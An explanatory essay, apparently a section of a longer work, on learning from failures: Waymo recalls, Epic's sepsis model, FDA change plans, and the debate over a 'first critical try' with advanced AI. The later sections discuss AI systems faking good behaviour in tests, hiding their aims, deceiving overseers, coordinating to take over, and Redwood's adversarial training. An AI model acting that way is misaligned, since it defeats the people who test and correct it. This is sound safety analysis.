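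In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

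A short period without violations after a fix can show that the violation rate has fallen, but showing that it has fallen by a large amount takes much longer. Suppose a city recorded an average of 1.5 violations per school week before a fix, and the cars drive as much afterwards. Two school weeks without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen. It would take 20 such weeks, or about half a school year, to show with the same confidence that it has fallen by at least 90%.

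None of these violations affects Waymo's crash results, because no collisions occurred. A company could meet all its injury targets while its cars still have a fault that might kill a child.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed but kept going, and the water carried it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt.

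The car had detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads when a lane may be too flooded to cross. Improving the detection of unfamiliar scenes would therefore not have been enough without also correcting the car's response.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The weakness may have existed for four years before the recall, even though the cars had driven a very long way. Floods deep enough to carry away a car are rare in any city, but much more common in some than in others. San Antonio was one of Waymo's new cities, and a good record in dry Phoenix would have been little evidence of how the cars would handle floods there.

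A warning had come about two weeks earlier, on 4 April, when another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. When a condition is this rare, a single case deserves an investigation, since waiting for enough cases to trigger a statistical alarm could take years.

On the day of the April 20 accident, Waymo restricted its service, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It could do this without first working out how to make the cars respond properly, and NHTSA wrote in May that the final remedy was still under development. The restriction relies on identifying the risk in advance, so a car could still encounter a sudden flood in an unexpected place.

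Freeway construction zones show the same cycle of restriction and repair, with less success. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first rounds:

- In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures.
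- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways.

In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after more cars entered construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway service across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed another recall over closed lanes and was still working on a fix. Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

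Construction zones vary far more than a list of planned closures can capture. The first repair improved how the cars handled closures, and the next addressed how they misjudged cones and other hazards, yet cars again entered closed lanes. Such repeated repairs suggest that a developer is fixing examples of a problem without having solved the general one. Before returning its cars to freeways, the developer would need to test them on kinds of closure it had not used in designing the repair.

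### A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals

Unlike the mistakes of driverless cars, many mistakes made by hospital software leave no visible trace. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a sepsis model built by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, before independent researchers published a thorough evaluation of the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried one out in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. They compared the scores from before sepsis began with their own record of which patients developed it, based on official surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes combined with clinical signs.

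The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. At a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended for alerts, the results were as follows:

| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| Alerts | 6,971 |
| Alerts for patients who developed sepsis | 843 |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the septic patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Even a correct alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

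The study covered one academic health system, and other hospitals might have had better results. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced either false alerts or missed patients, but not both, and it would not have changed the AUC.

In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The four-system validation described earlier tested an updated version, whose thresholds did not carry over between health systems even after local tuning.

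A later study at Michigan helps explain how the original model could look better than it was. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured an AUC of 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which are of little use to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

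### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that success at an outside hospital can't establish that a model will be reliable at the next one, or stay reliable where it is. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and regularly while it is in use.

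The Epic results support testing models locally, and changes in patients and treatment support repeating those tests. External validation still helps a hospital choose what to buy, because it can rule out weak products before anyone spends money on a local trial. A local test is also only as reliable as the hospital's records. If doctors there often fail to diagnose sepsis, the model can miss the same patients and still score well.

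Frequent tests need a steady supply of known errors, which is hard to get for missed patients. In the earlier example of hospital B, checking a random tenth of the patients without an alarm finds only four or five missed cases in ten weeks. Suppose staff investigate when they find nine or more in that time, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. If the number of missed patients doubles, this rule takes 18 weeks on average to trigger an investigation. The rule for 500 fully reviewed cases triggers one in about two weeks, with a similar rate of false alarms.

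Staff could shorten the wait by examining more patients or concentrating on those just below the threshold. Both require doctors' time, which small hospitals often lack. These hospitals could share the work by agreeing on one definition of sepsis and pooling their reviews, as long as they also report each hospital's results separately.

### Planned changes to approved software

When local tests reveal a problem, a hospital or its supplier has to change the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears software that counts as a medical device, and a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Regulators can catch bad updates this way, but the review also delays improvements.

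Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The developer can then make the planned changes without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, recommends that the plan have three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will control the risks.

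For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow retraining every six months on recent records from the same kinds of patients. It could require each new version to miss no more than 10% of septic patients in a fresh test set, and to meet a separate limit for transplant patients. If a version fails either test, the developer may not release it under the plan. The plan could also allow different versions for different hospitals. It could not extend an alarm approved for adults to children, because changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

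A plan like this suits foreseeable drift. It would probably have been less useful against a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, in which a planned improvement to one function disrupted another. To catch such a fault, the required tests have to cover both what the update is meant to improve and what the system already did well.

These rules also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device. American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, and Epic's original sepsis model came into wide use without FDA clearance, so hospitals can't assume that an alarm in their records system has been through this process.

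### Who sees the errors and who pays for them

Driving errors often have witnesses. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation that month based on a mandatory crash report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Errors that don't cause a crash are easier to miss. Much of what the public knows about the school-bus violations comes from cameras that the Austin district had put on its buses to catch human drivers. When hospital software misses a case of sepsis, the error may go unnoticed, because the patient was already ill and nobody knows what an earlier warning would have changed.

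Waymo also corrects errors much faster, mainly because it owns all its cars. It restricted driving near floods within a day, and finished installing a fix for the school-bus error eight weeks after the first known case. For the Epic model, three years passed between the last patients in the Michigan study and the report that Epic had overhauled it, and hospitals then had to adopt the new version one by one. But when Waymo can change every car at once, one faulty release can spread a new mistake through the whole fleet, as happened in September 2025. Updating a few cars first limits that danger if the company waits long enough for the relevant errors to appear, which for school buses means waiting for school days.

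The errors and extra work involved in a trial often fall on people other than those who gain from what is learned. Waymo pays for its recalls and loses income when it suspends a service, so it has a financial reason to prevent repeated failures. But children boarding a bus take part in the trial without agreeing to it, and the Austin district had to use its own staff's time to document violations. In hospitals, nurses answer the false alarms, doctors spend time on local validation, and patients suffer from the missed cases. A supplier that has already sold its model bears little of this burden unless the contract requires it to bear more. A hospital can shift some of the burden to the supplier by making payment depend on the results of a silent trial with its own patients and requiring the supplier to pay for tests after every update.

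## When a serious failure leaves no second attempt

Waymo could keep correcting how its cars behaved around school buses because the early violations injured nobody. Some failures would destroy the means of recovering from them, so developers could not use them to improve the next version. The low-stakes argument for learning from mistakes does not apply to such failures. The theorems on asking for help guarantee only as much protection as the mentor would provide. The most debated case is a future AI system capable of killing or permanently disempowering everyone.

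### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people have to align very capable AI with their intentions on the "first critical try". He calls a try critical if the system is so capable that failing to align it would kill everyone.

Developers have to train such a system where it could do little harm if it were badly aligned, and later use it where it could do a great deal. Its alignment therefore has to generalise from safe conditions to dangerous ones without a serious mistake, because a mistake there could be lethal and leave developers no chance to correct the system and try again.

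Yudkowsky expects this shift to be very large. A more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, and some problems may appear only once it has them. For example, a system might have no reason to act against its operators until it believes it would succeed. A rapid gain in ability could also break many safeguards at once. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but late in the process people invented contraception.

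Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked in more capable systems. He thinks they are unlikely to do all three.

He thinks researchers would work out which alignment ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also does not demand perfection and would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

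His conclusion depends on three premises: that failure would be irreparable, that it is fairly likely, and that experience in safe conditions teaches too little about dangerous ones. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### What irreparability proves

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that no irreparable risk allows a second attempt after failure. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison. People drink anyway because the water is almost certainly safe. A failure matters more if it is irreparable, but that is not evidence of how likely it is.

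Avoiding an irreparable failure also means avoiding it on every later try. Suppose a company releases 20 generations of a system, each with an independent 2% chance of such a failure. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

Later risks may be lower than the first. Carlsmith notes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that a first success would be evidence that the company's approach works, and that the company could use the safe system's help with the next one.

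Developers can face a substantial risk without having to perform some difficult task correctly, because they may be unsure whether the danger exists. For example, they might not know whether ordinary training ever produces a system that pretends to share their aims in order to gain power later. If it doesn't, they could succeed without learning to prevent it. Carlsmith still considers it extremely frightening to go ahead while the risk seems large.

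People have sometimes succeeded at complex projects on the first attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing. Engineers prepared for it by working in similar conditions with lower stakes until they were confident enough to attempt the landing. He thinks the main worry about AI is that developers may be unable to prepare in this way.

The moon landing shows that such preparation can work, but it is a limited guide to AI. A failure would have killed the astronauts, but other people could have tried again. The engineers also didn't have to account for deception by what they were studying. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences study something that may be working to make the researchers wrong.

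*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* makes a less encouraging comparison with software, which very rarely works on its first test. But developers would have tested an advanced AI system many times before it became dangerous, so the comparison applies mainly to whatever those tests could not cover.

### Whether a critical try has to arise

A critical try arises only if AI systems reach a position from which they could take over. Carlsmith's 2024 essay distinguishes four such positions by how power is distributed between the systems and everyone else.

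| Position | What a takeover would require | How people could avoid the position |
|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems could take over together | They all try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AI to restrain other AI, and keep the systems from coordinating |
| Many systems could disempower people by acting separately at about the same time | Many of them seek power within a short period | Harder, because preventing coordination is not enough |
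| Many systems could disempower people by acting separately over a long period | Many of them seek power, even months apart | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over, and he thinks they might succeed. He is less hopeful about groups of systems. A company might need a very capable AI to defend its computers against an equally capable AI hacker, and an army might need AI to match another army's. As more defence depends on AI, the systems that protect people from one another could together become too powerful to resist. He thinks some group of systems will probably become that powerful if development continues unabated.

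Systems that never communicate could still act at the same time. A war might make it easier for many of them to seize power, or one system's visible attempt might encourage others to join in.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doubts that people can rely on a balance between AI systems. He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would find ways to cooperate with each other and leave people out, and that one developer's restraint would only delay a dangerous system, because others would build one later.

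The critical try may not begin at a definite moment. Carlsmith notes that a system's chance of taking over need not jump from zero to certainty, so a series of systems might each have a somewhat better chance than the last. Developers could then pass through a period of serious risk without knowing exactly when it started.

### Many tries before the critical one

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that AI improves gradually and that people will have many informative tries. He argues that each generation of systems does somewhat longer and more responsible work than the last, so developers can see which alignment methods keep working as capability grows. He also argues that people with AI assistants become better at defence.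 Because different AI skills pass the human level at different times, he expects no single step from harmless to all-powerful.

If systems began to pursue hidden aims, Barak would expect increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone. A system that is unreliable at most tasks is unlikely to hide its intentions perfectly. Many companies would also be running many copies, and some might be caught even if each copy judged its chances correctly.

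Barak thinks current alignment methods won't be good enough for much more capable systems, and that people might see the failures but not deal with them. He also accepts that AI systems built into much of the world's infrastructure could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once. His disagreement is about how much warning people would get.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a partly critical response to the book, adds that researchers may have far more experience directing AI by the time anyone can build such a system. The book would need to show that this experience makes little difference.

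One reply to Barak is that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between a failure people can study and one that kills them. However small the steps, developers have to apply lessons from failures they could study to a system capable of a fatal one.

A commenter on Barak's post illustrates this with an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. The AI does nothing suspicious until it thinks its chance is 23%, so nobody sees any sign of danger for 22 days. If developers can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If they stop it, they can study what happened. If the AI instead waits until it thinks its chance is 99%, the same overestimate makes it act only when its real chance is 94%.

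Developers would know neither the AI's threshold nor its true chance of success. The test could also cause the disaster they hoped to prevent, because even the favourable version has an 18% chance of ending in takeover.

The pace of progress also affects how useful a warning is. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill says his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring three to five years' worth of progress. At that pace, if researchers took six months to understand a failure, systems would advance in that time as much as they now do in about two years, and the lesson might come from a system quite unlike the newest one.

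### Systems that behave well in tests

Gradual deployment would give much less warning if a system could tell when it was being tested. Supporters of Yudkowsky's view compare this to judging a colleague by how he acts when he pretends to be dictator of a town, then making him the real dictator of a country. He might behave well while pretending because he knows he has no real power. Barak answers that AI systems would take on real work in stages, perhaps first as interns and later as managers, and would have to seem helpful at every stage.

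The amount that developers learn from clean tests depends on how often a system with hidden aims would give itself away. Let $b$ be the probability, before testing, that it has such aims, and $s$ the chance that it reveals them in any one test. If the tests are independent and a harmless system always passes, the probability of hidden aims after $n$ clean tests is

$$\frac{b(1-s)^n}{b(1-s)^n + 1-b}$$

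Suppose $b$ is 10% and developers run 300 tests.

| Chance of revealing the aims in each test | Probability of hidden aims after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 10% |

If the system never reveals its aims, more tests of the same kind won't help. Barak in effect expects occasional slips, which are easier to catch in large deployments. If each of 10,000 copies had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing its aims, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so the real chance could be much lower.

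Developers may also misread an apparent improvement. If they train a system whenever they catch it deceiving them, they may remove its hidden aims or only teach it to hide them better. A commenter on Barak's post raises this problem and adds that the systems researchers catch may differ from more capable systems that nobody can catch, so a method that works on the first group might fail on the second.

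Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. Developers make the system follow instructions in safe conditions, check that it isn't faking good behaviour there, make its obedience carry over to dangerous conditions, and ensure that the instructions rule out seizing power. He thinks preventing faking is the hardest, because a system that fakes well looks the same from the outside as a safe one. The training for obedience can tolerate some errors, because a system that cheats on a task won't necessarily try to kill anyone.

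Developers could get some of the evidence from inside the system, by examining its written reasoning or studying how its internal calculations produce its decisions. Carlsmith cautions that written reasoning already sometimes misrepresents how a model reached its answer, and that no current method can fully explain a model's internal workings. He is more hopeful about testing behaviour on a scale that would be impossible with people. AI assistants could help researchers try a huge range of safe situations and learn what causes bad behaviour.

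Fewer situations remain safe as systems improve, though. Even if a model poses no danger in conversation, a much more capable successor might be able to manipulate the tester.

### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Researchers can learn more from safe conditions by deliberately searching for failures. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs on which a model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs.

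The team used a sentence that injures a character in a story as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. The team counted it as a failure when the classifier let through a sentence that introduced an injury.

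The team trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples that fooled it, and another language model then paraphrased those examples. Finally, contractors rewrote excerpts using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it.

In the final system, the classifier blocked any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. At this strict limit, it blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences in ordinary use, but people judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. After blocking a sentence, the system could propose another, which many real tasks wouldn't allow.

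| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Missed injuries in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The training roughly doubled the time that deliberate attacks took but produced no measurable improvement on ordinary cases. The sample was too small to reveal a slight improvement. With two misses in 2,447 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence. To support an upper limit of one in a million, the team would have needed about three million injurious sentences with no misses. Only 2.4% of sampled sentences were injurious, so people would have had to label more than 120 million sentences to find that many.

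A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal, a system that let through no descriptions of injury that the team could find. It also described the team's first account as too positive. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a graphic description of an injury that the classifier rated as only 0.10% likely to be injurious.

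Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries, which would be another shortcut. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new kinds of failure.

The result is weak evidence about whether developers could align a very capable system. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and often failed because it didn't understand that an injury had occurred. A system that took over the world, by contrast, would need great skill, and Redwood's researchers thought failures that require skill might be easier to train away, because a capable system only has to refrain from causing them. They next turned to simpler tasks that a program could check, so they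 could attack and retrain models much faster.

By 2025 developers still had not solved the wider problem of making AI systems behave well under deliberate attack. Carlsmith wrote that they found this very hard even when the systems were capable of good behaviour and people could recognise it.

### Tests and pauses in 2026

In 2026, AI laboratories found serious but not catastrophic failures in their own systems, and then paused training or withheld a model. These events support Barak's prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear while people could still respond. They also show that a laboratory will sometimes accept a delay in order to act on a warning.

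Some laboratories ran tests that they believed were isolated but that affected real organisations. The testers had misjudged which conditions were safe, and people outside the laboratories bore some of the harm. Yudkowsky had warned in *AGI Ruin* that operators used to safe conditions are also in unfamiliar territory when they work with dangerous systems. The laboratories could still study these mistakes and improve their methods. With a system able to take over, a similar mistake could turn a test into the critical try, where failure leaves no second attempt.

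Neither side can settle the main dispute with these events. The failures show that some systems misbehave where people can see it, but they can't show how many others would behave well until misbehaviour had a real chance of success. A pause after a visible failure gives little evidence of what a laboratory would do if its tests found no problem but its researchers still suspected one.

### Evidence that would change the argument

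Yudkowsky's conclusion that disaster is close to certain depends on all three premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to reject it. Justifying the construction of such a system requires stronger evidence, because even a modest chance of killing everyone could be unacceptable. Barak's case rests mainly on the claim that lessons from weaker systems will transfer. Carlsmith's proposal to distribute power would make it less likely that a single system's failure is irreparable.

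One of Barak's critics says he would change his expectations if models almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their ability, for example if they stopped deleting whole codebases or lying in their written reasoning. A full explanation of how the early language model GPT-2 Small works would also affect his view. Another critic says he would expect several chances to learn if AI systems repeatedly seized a company's computers, or deceived its leaders into trusting them, and were caught before doing anything worse. He thinks progress will be too fast for that to happen.

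Barak would expect misaligned systems to cause increasingly serious failures before any catastrophe. A system that hid harmful aims through years of varied use and was discovered only by accident would be strong evidence against this view. So would a very large failure with no similar, smaller failures before it.

Researchers could test the claim about transfer more directly by predicting, before each new generation of systems gets more freedom, how it will behave. Frequent errors in these predictions would suggest that lessons from weaker systems carry over poorly. Accurate predictions over many generations would support Barak's view, especially if they covered systems that had good reason to hide their aims. But all the predictions would concern systems that could not yet take over, so people would still have to judge how much the first system capable of doing so would differ from them.
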